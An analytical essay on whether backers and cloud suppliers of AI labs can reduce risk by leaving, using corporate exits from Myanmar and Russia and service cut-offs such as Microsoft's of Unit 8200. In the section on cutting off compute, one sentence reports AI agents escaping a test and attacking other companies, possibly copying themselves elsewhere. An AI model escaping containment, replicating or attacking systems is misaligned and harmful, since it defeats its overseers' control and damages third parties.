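It also treats staying and leaving as a single choice, although a backer can ask for the measure first and leave if the lab refuses. At a 30% chance of replacement, this removes 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 3.2 = 3.54 units, compared with 3.2 for leaving immediately. The advantage is small, and a long delay would cancel it. But a backer that is hard to replace can make a stronger threat. If that raises *p* to 0.4, asking first removes 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3.2 = 5.92 units. So the backers whose departure would do the most good usually have the most to gain from asking first, as long as they are prepared to leave.

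Backers of real labs know some of these quantities much better than others. The chance of replacement, *r*, is 1 for existing shares, so *g* drops out. In this comparison, selling them therefore can't beat staying unless it starts a spiral or frees money for something better. Ordinary shareholders at Anthropic have very little influence, so *p* is close to zero and their choice barely affects the risk. Investors in a new funding round can estimate *r* from how many others want to join, and suppliers can estimate it from prices and waiting times for machines.

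The 18% success rate in the 2015 study of engagement is a weak guide to *p*, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI labs. Nobody has measured *d* either, and estimates of the most serious risks differ so much that *g* and *x* are mostly guesses.

A backer can choose without knowing the absolute risk, though, because multiplying *g*, *d* and *x* by the same number doesn't change which choice is better. Two backers whose estimates of a lab's danger differ by a factor of 100 could still agree on whether to leave it. Each needs to know roughly how the safety measure compares with the loss of its money or machines, and how much worse its successor would be.

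## What happened when companies left Myanmar and Russia

Companies that left Myanmar after its 2021 coup, or Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, provide much better evidence than the AI industry does so far about whether others replace a company that leaves. In most of the well-known cases, someone else took over the business and kept it running, and the new operator was often closer to the government the company wanted to get away from.

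### Telenor's sale of its Myanmar network

Telenor, a phone company 54% owned by the Norwegian state, started operating in Myanmar in 2014 and had about 18 million customers there by 2021. On 1 February 2021 the army overthrew the elected government. It then demanded records of particular customers, including names, addresses, call logs and last known locations. It also wanted Telenor to switch on "lawful intercept" equipment, which lets the authorities listen to calls as they happen. Telenor had bought, installed and tested this equipment but never switched it on, partly because doing so would have breached sanctions.

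Telenor had no plan for leaving, according to the Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2025), which concluded a complaint under the OECD's guidelines. After the coup it compared three ways out:

- handing its licence back to the government
- shutting the network down overnight
- selling the business.

Telenor chose to sell its Myanmar business to keep phones working for its customers, hospitals and banks, and to protect the jobs of its 734 local staff. In July 2021 it announced a sale to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. Telenor argued that the sale would preserve an operator independent of the regime.

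The regime had to approve Telenor's sale of its Myanmar business to M1, and by November it was publicly known that the regime would insist on a local majority owner. M1 teamed up with Shwe Byain Phyu, a Myanmar group with close ties to the army. Telenor checked the group's background but never spoke to it, and let the sale go ahead in March 2022. As far as the Contact Point knew, the contract didn't require the buyer to adopt any human rights policies. M1 had told Telenor only that it hoped to continue work on human rights.

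The new owners also got the customer records and the intercept equipment. Telenor considered deleting the records, but its data centre was in an area under martial law. The company feared that soldiers would notice before the deletion was finished, and that its staff could face execution.

Telenor had been handing records to the army before the sale. *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne* (Hasselgård and Nordahl, 2026) reports that the company has admitted never refusing a request from the junta. Telenor's published figures show that it complied with 96% of 153 requests in 2021, so the roughly six refusals must have come in January, before the coup. Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, found that the army received data on about 1,300 customers, nearly 500 of whom risked arrest as a result.

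So the new owners could hardly have been worse than Telenor at protecting those records. The sale probably made a difference to the intercept equipment, which Telenor had refused to activate. An independent study, which Telenor paid for under an agreement with the complainants, advised people in 2024 to assume that interception was active on all four mobile networks. But Telenor has acknowledged that it would probably have activated the equipment itself if the army had threatened its staff. Its refusal might not have lasted much longer, so the sale may have done less harm than a comparison with Telenor's conduct in 2021 suggests.

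### The complaint and the court cases

SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, complained to the Contact Point in July 2021 on behalf of 474 Myanmar groups. In December they asked for an assurance that Telenor wouldn't transfer customer data while the case was open. Mediation didn't begin until June 2022 because Telenor had asked to postpone it until its staff were safe. By then the new owners already had the data.

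The Contact Point accepted that Telenor faced grave dangers, but found that the company shouldn't have put its own employees first in every case without weighing the danger to customers. It also found that Telenor should have reassessed the sale once it knew about the local partner. Telenor gave the Contact Point a human rights assessment from November 2021, but the assessment covered abandoning the business and insolvency, not the sale Telenor had chosen.

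Telenor and the complainants couldn't agree on a fund to protect people from misuse of their data. The complainants asked for $180 million, or $10 per former customer, to pay for things like secure communications and emergency grants. Telenor wanted the scheme only to raise awareness of digital risks. The Contact Point recommended that Telenor help design and pay for a fund. Telenor (2025) disputed several of the Contact Point's conclusions.

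The most useful criticism of Telenor is that it could have decided before the coup which records it really needed to keep. Myanmar's army had kept a great deal of power and had driven out much of the Rohingya population in 2017, so Telenor had reason to plan for a return to military rule. By the time deleting records might have led to someone's death, it had only bad options.

In April 2026 a Swedish non-profit, the Justice and Accountability Initiative, brought a class action against Telenor in Norway over 1,253 phone numbers, seeking about €9,000 per customer, or roughly €11 million in total. SOMO's *Myanmar customers sue Telenor for sharing private data with military* describes two of the cases. The army requested the call logs of Zeya Thaw, a rapper and former member of parliament, on 31 October 2021, arrested him on 18 November and executed him the following year. The authorities re-arrested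 Aung Thu, an activist, at the prison gate as he was about to be freed, less than a month after asking for his data. SOMO supports the claimants. The Contact Point couldn't establish whether Telenor's data led to harm in any particular case, but thought it probable that the data had been "part of a puzzle" that helped the army identify people.

On 15 September 2026 Norwegian police raided Telenor's headquarters. They are investigating whether it aided crimes against humanity and breached sanctions by transferring the surveillance equipment without permission, according to The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026). Telenor says it had "no real choice" and is cooperating. Two days after the raid, the district court allowed the class action to proceed, as Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken* reports, and Telenor has appealed. No court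 has decided whether it is liable. Leaving in 2022 didn't end Telenor's legal risk, and the way it left added to that risk.

### Gas and beer in Myanmar

TotalEnergies of France and Chevron of the United States were partners in Yadana, a large offshore gas field in Myanmar. The other partners were PTTEP, a Thai company, and MOGE, the state oil and gas company that the junta now controls. Gas was one of the junta's main sources of foreign currency. In January 2022 TotalEnergies and Chevron announced they would leave.

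They left without selling. Under the partners' agreement, the share of a partner that withdraws passes to those that remain, in proportion to what they already hold:

| Partner | Before the exits | After TotalEnergies left, July 2022 | After Chevron left, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TotalEnergies | 31.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Chevron | 28.3% | 41.1% | 0 |
| PTTEP | 25.5% | 37.1% | 63.0% |
| MOGE | 15.0% | 21.8% | 37.0% |

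MOGE's share more than doubled, and it paid nothing for the increase. The gas kept flowing because PTTEP took over running the field. In 2021, TotalEnergies and Chevron had kept some money from the junta by voting to suspend dividends from the company that owned the pipeline, which they could do only because they were shareholders.

The gas companies that left Myanmar without a buyer gave away a valuable asset, partly to the organisation whose conduct had made them leave. That does not mean they should simply have stayed, since the junta also collected taxes and its share of the gas while they were there.

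Kirin, a Japanese drinks company, owned 51% of Myanmar Brewery, and a conglomerate that belongs to the army owned the rest. Kirin announced within days of the coup that it would end the partnership, but the exit took almost two years. The brewery bought back Kirin's shares for about 22.4 billion yen, which left the army's conglomerate as the sole owner.

The buyback was still better than handing over the shares for nothing. The brewery paid for them with its own money, so the army ended up owning the whole company, but the company had less money.

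### How many companies left Russia

Early reports suggested a mass departure from Russia. A list kept at Yale University eventually named more than 1,000 companies that had announced some reduction in their Russian business. Many had paused advertising or new investment but kept everything they owned there.

Simon Evenett and Niccolò Pisani, two academics in Switzerland, counted completed sales instead. They used company records to identify 1,404 companies from the EU and the G7 countries that had active subsidiaries in Russia when the invasion began. They looked for evidence that each had got rid of at least one. By late November 2022, fewer than 9% had done so. The companies that left accounted for about 15% of the group's employees in Russia but only about 6.5% of its profits, so the more profitable businesses tended to stay.

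The Kyiv School of Economics covers more companies and more home countries. B4Ukraine's *The Business of Leaving* gives its count for July 2023:

| Status | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had sold or liquidated their Russian business | 262 | 8% |
| In the process of leaving | 482 | 14% |
| Had suspended operations | 722 | 21% |
| Still operating | 1,912 | 57% |

The two results are similar but measure different things. Evenett and Pisani counted a company even if it had sold only one of three Russian subsidiaries, whereas the Kyiv figure is for companies that had sold or liquidated their Russian business. The Kyiv count also came eight months later and included companies from countries that hadn't imposed sanctions, and those companies had less reason to leave. People could make the departure look large by citing the Yale list or small by citing either of the others.

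Some large companies finished leaving after both counts were made, including Heineken in August 2023 and Unilever in October 2024. These figures don't cover what happened to the businesses afterwards.

### Discounts, the exit tax and approved buyers

Russia started requiring government approval for sales by companies from "unfriendly" countries, meaning those that had imposed sanctions. A commission had to accept the buyer and the price. It demanded a large discount on the market value, as well as a payment to the state budget, officially a voluntary contribution but widely known as the exit tax. The terms got worse over time. For a business worth $100 million, they were roughly these:

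| Rules in force | Highest price | Payment to the state | What a seller that bore the whole payment would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $50 million | $15 million | $35 million |
| From October 2024 | $40 million | $35 million | $5 million |

A company that waited a year for a better deal could therefore lose most of what it was trying to save. The discount also benefited the buyer, whom the government had approved.

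Companies could also lose their businesses. In July 2023 President Putin placed the Russian businesses of Danone, a French dairy company, and Carlsberg, a Danish brewer, under the temporary management of a state agency. Both had already said they wanted to leave, and Carlsberg had signed a sale agreement a few weeks earlier. Danone's business went to a nephew of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya, to run, and an old acquaintance of Putin took charge of Baltika, Carlsberg's Russian brewery.

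Russia later returned the shares it had seized from Danone and Carlsberg so that the companies could sell to buyers it accepted, on terms they could scarcely negotiate. Danone sold in 2024 for about 17.7 billion roubles, and Carlsberg sold Baltika that December for about $320 million to a company owned by two of its managers.

Companies that stayed could also lose their businesses. Rockwool, a Danish insulation maker, argued that leaving would hand the Russian state a well-functioning business and more income. The state seized its four factories anyway in January 2026. B4Ukraine cites a Danish report that the seized business then announced a donation of 600 million roubles to equip Russian soldiers.

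### Whether leaving still mattered

The Kyiv School of Economics estimates that foreign companies still in Russia have paid about $60 billion in taxes since the invasion, including $20 billion in 2024. The $60 billion is roughly half of Russia's military budget for one year. It overstates what Russia would have lost if all these companies had sold their businesses, because the buyers would have paid taxes too.

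Suppose a foreign-owned factory in Russia is worth $100 million and pays $10 million a year in tax. If the owner closes it, the state loses $10 million a year. If the owner sells it under the 2024 rules, the state gets $35 million immediately. If the buyer then runs the factory less well and pays only $5 million a year in tax, the lost tax takes seven years to cancel out that payment. If the owner had sold to the same buyer in spring 2022, before the exit tax, the state would have been worse off from the first year. This is a strong argument for leaving early and a weaker one for selling late.

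The Russian state could take over foreign companies' factories more easily than it could replace their technology. Renault sold its majority stake in AvtoVAZ, which makes Lada cars, to a Russian state institute in May 2022 for a token price, with an option to buy it back within six years. The state got the factories, but parts were missing, and Ladas were soon being built without airbags or anti-lock brakes. Russian car production fell by about two-thirds that year. Renault's exit was only one cause, since sanctions and the departure of parts suppliers accounted for much of the fall. Chinese carmakers then filled much of the gap and had roughly half of the Russian market for new cars by 2023. The Russian state lost good technology for only a year or two, though that mattered during a war.

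Foreign brands also helped make wartime Russia look normal, and ordinary Russians could see them leave. McDonald's sold its restaurants and withdrew its name. Nobody has a good measure of how much this mattered.

The exits did, however, clearly enrich insiders. Société Générale, a French bank, sold its Russian subsidiary Rosbank to a company belonging to Vladimir Potanin, one of Russia's richest men, and expected to lose about €3.2 billion on its exit. The commission's rules made bargains like this routine. But the taxes of a foreign company that stays help pay for the war, whereas selling a bank cheaply to a rich man doesn't necessarily make the war easier to fight. Enriching insiders therefore probably did less harm than staying would have, unless the buyer also got something useful to the army.

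### What a responsible exit from Russia would have required

Besides leaving quickly and avoiding abusive buyers, B4Ukraine expects a company to support its workers and the communities affected.

The coalition's most demanding idea is "capability extraction", which goes well beyond the UN and OECD guidance. The departing company takes away what it can and disables the rest, so that the new owner gets a building and some machines but not the software, patents, designs or technical support that made them valuable. Cisco, an American network equipment maker, reportedly destroyed unsold stock worth tens of millions of dollars rather than leave it in Russia. If a company can't find an acceptable buyer, B4Ukraine wants it to write the business off.

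These aims can conflict, as the coalition's own cases show. It treats Société Générale as a good example because the bank signed its sale within seven weeks of the invasion and completed it in under three months, yet the buyer was the kind of insider the coalition warns against. Unilever took two and a half years to leave. It spent the last year or so separating its computer systems and supply chains from the Russian business, while still running four factories and paying tax there.

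The B4Ukraine coalition is most critical of Raiffeisen, an Austrian bank that still operates in Russia and paid about $491 million in tax there in 2023. Raiffeisen has cited legal barriers and the difficulty of getting its profits out. The coalition wants it to write off the Russian business rather than sell to a buyer the Kremlin approves.

It takes a stricter view of taxes than the UN human rights office, which advised in 2023 that paying tax to an abusive government doesn't normally involve a company in the abuses, with an exception for very large taxpayers. Raiffeisen might well fall under that exception, though a small foreign bakery wouldn't.

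Writing a business off may not shut it down, because the state can reopen an abandoned factory. Write-offs work best when the value lies in things the company can take away or switch off. A brewery is mostly tanks, buildings and local staff, so it is hard to close for good. Wiping a phone company's records would have been technically simple but life-threatening for the people who had to do it.

### What decided who took over

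| Company | Who took over | Who settled it | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telenor | M1 and an army-linked majority owner | The junta | Network, customer records, intercept equipment |
| TotalEnergies and Chevron | PTTEP and the junta's own company | The partners' agreement | The gas field and its income |
| Kirin | The army's conglomerate | The only other shareholder | The brewery, minus the money it paid Kirin |
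| Société Générale | Potanin's company | The seller, within Russian rules | A working bank |
| Danone and Carlsberg | State managers, then approved buyers | The Russian government | Factories, local staff and sales networks |

There were few potential buyers in every case. Foreign companies were trying to leave at the same time, sanctions ruled out many local buyers, and few outsiders wanted to buy into a dictatorship or a war economy. Someone with a veto could then choose among the remaining buyers. In Telenor's case the veto mattered more than the seller's vetting, since M1 wasn't the owner the junta wanted.

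MOGE and the army's conglomerate gained without having to outbid anyone because they were already partners. Kirin and the gas companies had accepted this risk years earlier, when they chose their partners and signed agreements that determined what would happen if a partner left.

How much a new owner gained depended on what the departing company left behind. The buyers of Telenor's network got records that could help the army find its opponents, which the new owner of a dairy would not get.

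Companies had warning in both countries, but it helped only those that acted on it. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, eight years before the full invasion of Ukraine, and Myanmar's army had never really given up power. When the crisis came, companies had a few weeks or months before the government tightened its rules, and Société Générale used that time to leave Russia. The Contact Point concluded that companies should plan a responsible exit before they enter an unstable market.

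### Which of these conditions hold for an AI lab

A backer leaving a US lab can expect several of these conditions to be much better. No soldiers will threaten its staff, and it can sue if the government treats it unfairly, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon blacklisted it. There is no exit tax, and there are usually many buyers. Shareholders can also leave more easily once a lab goes public, whereas in Russia the terms of exit only got worse.

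Selling shares also transfers less than selling a factory. A fund that sells 1% of a lab gives the buyer a claim on profits and perhaps a vote, but no customer records or equipment. The lab carries on as before, much as the gas field did, but the sale doesn't give anyone a new means of doing harm.

The closest parallel to Myanmar is a private lab that can refuse a buyer. Like the junta, it can choose the next owner, and it may prefer one that doesn't ask questions. The lab might also buy the shares itself, as Myanmar Brewery did. Suppose every share in a lab carries one vote, a founder owns 45%, and the lab buys back and cancels its most critical investor's 10%. The founder then owns 50%. The purchase also uses the lab's cash, which a sale to an outsider wouldn't, so it could slow the lab down. At Anthropic the founders already control the vote, so only the loss of cash would matter much.

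Telenor's experience also suggests that the seller in any private sale should keep the right to cancel if the buyer brings in a partner or resells its stake before the deal closes.

A cloud company is in a far better position than a factory owner because it keeps its machines when a contract ends. Its exit therefore almost automatically takes computing capacity away from the lab, and nobody else gets the data centre unless the cloud company sells it. Chips already sold to the lab, however, stay there after the chip maker leaves, as Renault's production lines stayed in Russia.

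Customer records are a more serious worry. A lab's models may have processed medical questions, legal documents and private conversations from millions of people, and a cloud company may store some of them. When the lab moves to another host, the records probably move too, possibly to a country whose government can demand them. The old host could delete its own copies but couldn't control the new ones. The host would do better to agree with the lab on how long to keep records and where they may go when they sign the original contract, while they can still discuss it calmly.

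A crisis could make leaving an AI lab more like leaving Russia. If a lab caused a major accident, many investors might try to sell in the same week, and the remaining buyers would be those least worried about accidents. If the government took control of the lab or restricted who could own it, officials would choose the next owners. A backer that had already decided what would make it leave, and had contract terms that let it, could leave before either happened.

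## Cutting off compute and what earlier service cut-offs show

A cloud company can stop serving a customer within hours and keep its machines. No cloud company is known to have done this to a leading AI lab over safety, so the best evidence comes from cases where technology companies cut off other customers over harm.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services it had been selling to Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit. Seven weeks earlier, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

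+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked documents and 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence. The Israeli military's Unit 8200 could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. Microsoft's engineers helped it build a separate area of Azure that could store the calls of millions of people. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though it is not publicly known how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the army had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the recordings had also saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks. The army said it follows international law and denied that Microsoft had stored or processed data for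 it.

In May, after interviewing dozens of employees, Microsoft (2025) reported no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used Azure to harm people. After the August reports, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Within six weeks, the lawyers had found evidence that supported parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. When Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the decision, he reminded staff that the company's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians (*Update on ongoing Microsoft review* gives the full message).

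The reviewers did not look at the recordings, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. They worked from Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages, which can show how much storage a customer buys but not what it stores. Microsoft also can't see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't obtain.

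The cut-off was narrow. Microsoft kept providing cybersecurity, and many other agreements with the ministry continued, including Office and Windows licences. The cut-off also probably came too late to affect the recordings. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of The Guardian's follow-up, reports that the unit held as much as 8,000 terabytes of calls and apparently moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon didn't respond to The Guardian's questions.

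A senior defence source told The Jerusalem Post that the cut-off did no harm to the army's operations, but Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) predicted a temporary drop in the efficiency of the analysis the army uses to prepare strikes. Israeli officials have a reason to play down any damage, but the early move makes their account plausible.

Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 with its factual findings unchanged. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* promises five improvements:

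- stricter reviews before it signs contracts connected with national security
- a review of how it oversees staff who hold foreign security clearances
- regular checks on whether its policies still fit when a project or a political situation changes
- clearer guidance for employees on what customers may do
- more ways for employees to report concerns, including an anonymous channel.

The anonymous channel may be the most useful of these, because employees near a customer often know what head office doesn't. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) summarises Israeli press reports that Microsoft had examined whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's head left in May 2026, as reportedly did several other managers. Microsoft's summary doesn't mention the departures.

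Human rights groups wanted much more. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) called the decision an important first step. With Amnesty International and other groups, Human Rights Watch asked Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and end those that contribute to abuses. It argued that the Guiding Principles require heightened due diligence in a conflict, and that Microsoft had been warned for years. EFF, a US digital rights group, credited Microsoft with doing more than Google and Amazon, but complained that it still hadn't explained exactly which services it had suspended. The National reports that in December 2025 Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal for an assessment of how well the company's human rights due diligence works.

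Some of the concern was that companies could cut off a service at all. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) warns that security agencies may stop relying on foreign cloud companies if those companies can do so alone and without notice. Israel's justice ministry had already warned in 2022 that French and German law could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Amazon and Google had agreed to build data centres in the country, partly to keep government data beyond the reach of foreign regulators. By 2026 the defence ministry's IT units had moved much of their cloud work to those two companies, and the ministry reportedly wanted to renew its Microsoft contract only on a smaller scale.

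Microsoft suspended the services linked to the harm and left the rest running, which is roughly what the Guiding Principles recommend. The groups' stronger criticism is therefore that Microsoft knew too little and acted too late.

### Amazon and Parler

Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. On 9 January 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS told Parler it would suspend the whole service just before midnight the next day. AWS said it had complained for weeks about posts that encouraged violence, and Parler admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that potentially did so.

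Parler sued AWS on the morning it went offline. It argued that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). But the next clause let AWS suspend or end the service immediately if Parler was in breach, and Parler didn't deny that it was. Parler also accused AWS of conspiring to help Twitter, a competitor, but offered no evidence that the two had acted together. On 21 January Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service, though the lawsuit continued.

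While Parler was offline, it relied on a Russian-owned service for a bare-bones web page (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*). It returned on 15 February, five weeks after the cut-off, on servers run by SkySilk, a small company near Los Angeles. WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host* describes a very slow site that wasn't accepting new users and didn't seem to work on phones. Older posts were no longer available (SiliconANGLE, 2021, *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host*).

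After AWS cut it off, Parler came back with stricter rules and promised to use an algorithm and human moderators to remove threats and incitement. This was roughly the change AWS had been asking for, but AWS was not solely responsible for it. Apple and Google had also suspended Parler from their app stores, and the company had replaced its chief executive.

### Cloudflare and Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is an online forum whose members have harassed people for years, including many transgender and autistic people. Cloudflare protected it from attacks that flood a website with traffic until it fails. In August 2022 a Canadian activist targeted by forum members started a campaign to get Cloudflare to drop the site.

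Cloudflare gave in to the campaign after 12 days and blocked Kiwi Farms on 3 September. Days earlier, it had published a policy against ending security services because of what a customer publishes. In *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022), the company cited an immediate threat to human life, said the danger was growing faster than police were responding, and predicted that the forum would find another provider.

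The forum survived, but with difficulty. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) traces what happened using the forum's posts and traffic. A Russian competitor of Cloudflare took over the site's protection but dropped it within two days. Other companies also cut it off, including several of the largest internet carriers, and the forum was completely down for about a week in September and another in October. Then the campaigners lost interest and the forum stabilised at about half its earlier activity. About 87% of casual users had left, but half of the core members stayed, and many newcomers arrived who became more abusive over their first weeks.

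Before the campaign, individual companies had dropped the forum many times with little effect on its activity. In July 2021 the company that registered the forum's web address gave it 14 days to move, and it stayed online. The disruption in 2022 happened because many companies withdrew in quick succession.

### What made the cut-offs effective

| | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Amazon and Parler | Cloudflare and Kiwi Farms |
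|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | 50 days after the first report | A day's notice, after weeks of complaints | 12 days after the campaign began |
| Grounds | Terms that ban mass surveillance of civilians | Terms that ban harmful content | Immediate threat to life |
| Replacement | Reportedly Amazon, possibly arranged before the cut-off | SkySilk, after five weeks | Several companies, with weeks of outages |
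| Known effect | Little or none, according to Israeli officials | Stricter moderation, old posts lost | Activity down by about half |

The customer's readiness seems to have mattered more than the supplier's size. Unit 8200 lost services from one of the world's largest cloud companies and apparently carried on, because it had weeks of warning and an alternative. Parler had neither. Kiwi Farms had some technical skill and a determined owner, so suppliers had to withdraw repeatedly to keep it offline.

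Warning a customer is fair, and the guidance on responsible exit recommends it, but it gives the customer time to move its data elsewhere. A public review also warns the customer, as Microsoft's did. Before announcing a review, a supplier worried about data leaving could ask a court or regulator to order the customer to preserve it.

None of these customers needed scarce machines. Parler's new host needed only ordinary servers, and Unit 8200 mainly needed storage. An AI lab can copy its data as easily as Unit 8200 did, but it can't easily find tens of thousands of advanced chips.

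### What a cut-off would do to an AI lab

Cutting off a lab's compute doesn't take away any model it has trained. A model's weights are the lab's most valuable possession and the easiest to move. If they take up 5 terabytes, copying them over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes about seven minutes, whereas copying 8,000 terabytes takes about a week. The lab will normally have copies elsewhere already, and it can run the model wherever it finds machines.

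A cut-off disrupts training more than it disrupts serving users. A large training run uses many thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so labs usually run it on machines that are close together and connected by very fast links. If the supplier switches these off, the run stops. The lab regularly saves its progress and can resume from the last copy, but it needs another cluster of similar size. If the new machines use a different kind of chip, such as Google's instead of Nvidia's, its engineers may also have to rewrite and retest much of their software. Serving users is easier to divide because a relatively small group of chips can answer each request, so any cloud with spare machines can take some of the work.

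Most of the largest labs now use several clouds. Suppose a lab rents 40 units of compute from company A, 35 from company B and 25 from company C, and uses 50 units to serve customers and 50 for training and research. If A cuts it off, 60 units remain. If the lab keeps serving all its customers, it has only 10 units left for training and research, so losing 40% of its compute cuts its capacity to develop new models by 80%. It might instead protect a promising training run and ration its customers, but then it would lose revenue that pays for the compute.

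A lab that used only company A would go dark, as Parler did, until another company had room for it.

One supplier can therefore slow a lab's next model a great deal but cannot withdraw the current one. This is useful if the danger is a future model, at least until the lab rents more machines. It achieves little against a model already in use, because the lab can keep serving it from other clouds. A cut-off is most clearly useful when the dangerous activity is running on the supplier's own machines. If AI agents had escaped a test and were attacking other companies, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, switching off the machines running them would stop them at once, unless they had already copied themselves elsewhere.

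In the example, the lab's safety tests would also have to share the remaining 10 units with its other work, and a lab in a hurry might cut the tests first. A supplier could reduce this risk by continuing to provide machines for testing while withholding the rest.

### Customers who would lose service

Parler claimed 15 million accounts when AWS cut it off, and its users had at most a day's notice. A leading AI lab has many more users. Some of them are hospitals, banks or software companies whose products depend on the lab's models.

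If a lab loses part of its compute, it will probably protect the customers who pay most or have contracts, and slow or restrict service for free users. If a cloud company also removes the lab's models from its marketplace, its own customers lose access to them. Many could switch to another lab's model on the same marketplace within days, but a hospital that has tested its software with one particular model might need months.

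These customers also give a large lab some protection that Parler never had, because the more hospitals depend on a lab, the harder it is for any supplier to carry out a threat to cut it off. A supplier that wants to keep the option of leaving should encourage the lab's customers to build software that works with more than one model.

### What ties suppliers to labs

Microsoft could afford to lose Unit 8200 as a customer. It had estimated internally that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. If the total was $500 million, that was $100 million a year, while Microsoft's annual revenue was above $280 billion. Amazon's contract with Anthropic guarantees Amazon an average of $11 billion a year, about 110 times that $100 million.

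Anthropic owes that money only as Amazon delivers the capacity. A supplier that withdraws therefore gives up the customer's commitment to pay, which was meant to protect the supplier against losing that customer.

New data centres make suppliers even more cautious, because they spend the money years before the lab pays. Suppose a supplier borrows $30 billion at 6% interest to build a data centre, relying on a lab's promise to rent it for $6 billion a year. The interest alone is $1.8 billion a year, and the supplier owes it even if it cuts the lab off and the building stands empty. The lenders may also have the right to approve any change to the contract that is supposed to repay them, so the supplier might need their agreement to leave.

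A small company that has built everything for one lab is in the weakest position to cut off that lab's compute. Even Oracle, despite its size, would struggle to replace its contracts with OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have many other customers, but they also have shares in the labs to protect.

Finally, a supplier may have no right to cut off service. AWS defeated Parler's initial request for an order restoring service largely because Parler had accepted standard terms and didn't deny breaking them. A large lab negotiates its own terms and would probably contest the breach. It is much harder to tell whether training a model without enough tests breaks a ban on "harmful" activity than whether a post calls for violence. Before ordering a supplier to continue, a court also considers whether the customer would suffer irreparable harm, and Judge Rothstein noted that a threat to drive a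 company out of business may qualify. Parler weakened that argument by conceding that money could make up for much of its loss. A lab in the middle of a training run could argue more convincingly that no payment would give it back the lost months.

A lab would also have a better antitrust argument than Parler had. AWS didn't host Twitter's main service at the time and had no social network of its own, whereas Google and Microsoft develop models that compete with those of the labs they serve.

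### Full cut-off and narrower steps

Narrower steps cost everyone less, but a lab can more easily get around some of them.

| Step | What the lab loses | How it could get around it | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off everything | All work on the supplier's machines | Rent elsewhere, probably over months and at higher prices | Severe if the lab has few other clouds |
| Pause one training run | Time on one model | Move the run to another cloud | Very small |
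| Delay new capacity | Growth, and possibly the next model | Order from a competitor | Small at first |

A lab with several clouds may be able to get around a pause on a training run by swapping its work between them, even though a pause looks like the most precise of these options because it stops only the dangerous work. In the earlier example, suppose company A lets the lab serve customers on its 40 units but not train a particular model. The lab could move customers onto A's machines and do the training on the B and C machines this frees. It would lose some time, and A would still earn its full rent.

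The pause works better if only A has a cluster large enough for the run, which is quite likely for the biggest models. It also works better if A's contract requires the lab to run the agreed tests wherever it trains the model, not only on A's machines. To enforce this, A would need information about the lab's work on other clouds, which the lab and those clouds would probably resist sharing. An independent auditor could confirm that the lab was complying without showing A the details.

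Delaying new capacity avoids the problem of swapping, because the lab doesn't have the machines yet. It also harms existing users least. But a delay announced today might not affect a lab's models for months. For a danger that develops slowly, such as a lab repeatedly shortening its tests, delay is probably the best first step. A full cut-off makes sense mainly in an emergency, or after the supplier has given customers time to move.

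### Who should have this power

There is a good case for letting suppliers cut off compute. They can act within hours, while courts and regulators can take months. Berger argues that courts tend to defer to governments on national security, so a technology company may be the only outside check on a surveillance programme. Similarly, a supplier could be the only outside check on a lab whose work a government wants to speed up.

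Cloudflare has made the strongest argument against cutting off service. Prince and Starzak write in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* that after the company dropped two extremist sites, in 2017 and 2019, many more authoritarian governments asked it to drop human rights organisations, often repeating Cloudflare's own reasons. They conclude that a company which protects a fifth of the web has no political legitimacy to decide who may stay online, and that courts and legislatures should decide instead. Tech Policy Press' *Is a Tech Company Ever Neutral?* replies that dropping extremists hasn't so far led companies to refuse the groups those extremists attack, and that police and courts have often ignored people who report online abuse. Both points are fair, but Cloudflare mostly refused the governments' requests, and a company with more to lose might comply.

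Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the US military. If the defence secretary had managed to make contractors drop Anthropic altogether in early 2026, the three companies would have had to cut off much of its compute. Making it easier for a few suppliers to stop a lab also makes it easier for a government to stop one by pressing those suppliers, whatever its reasons.

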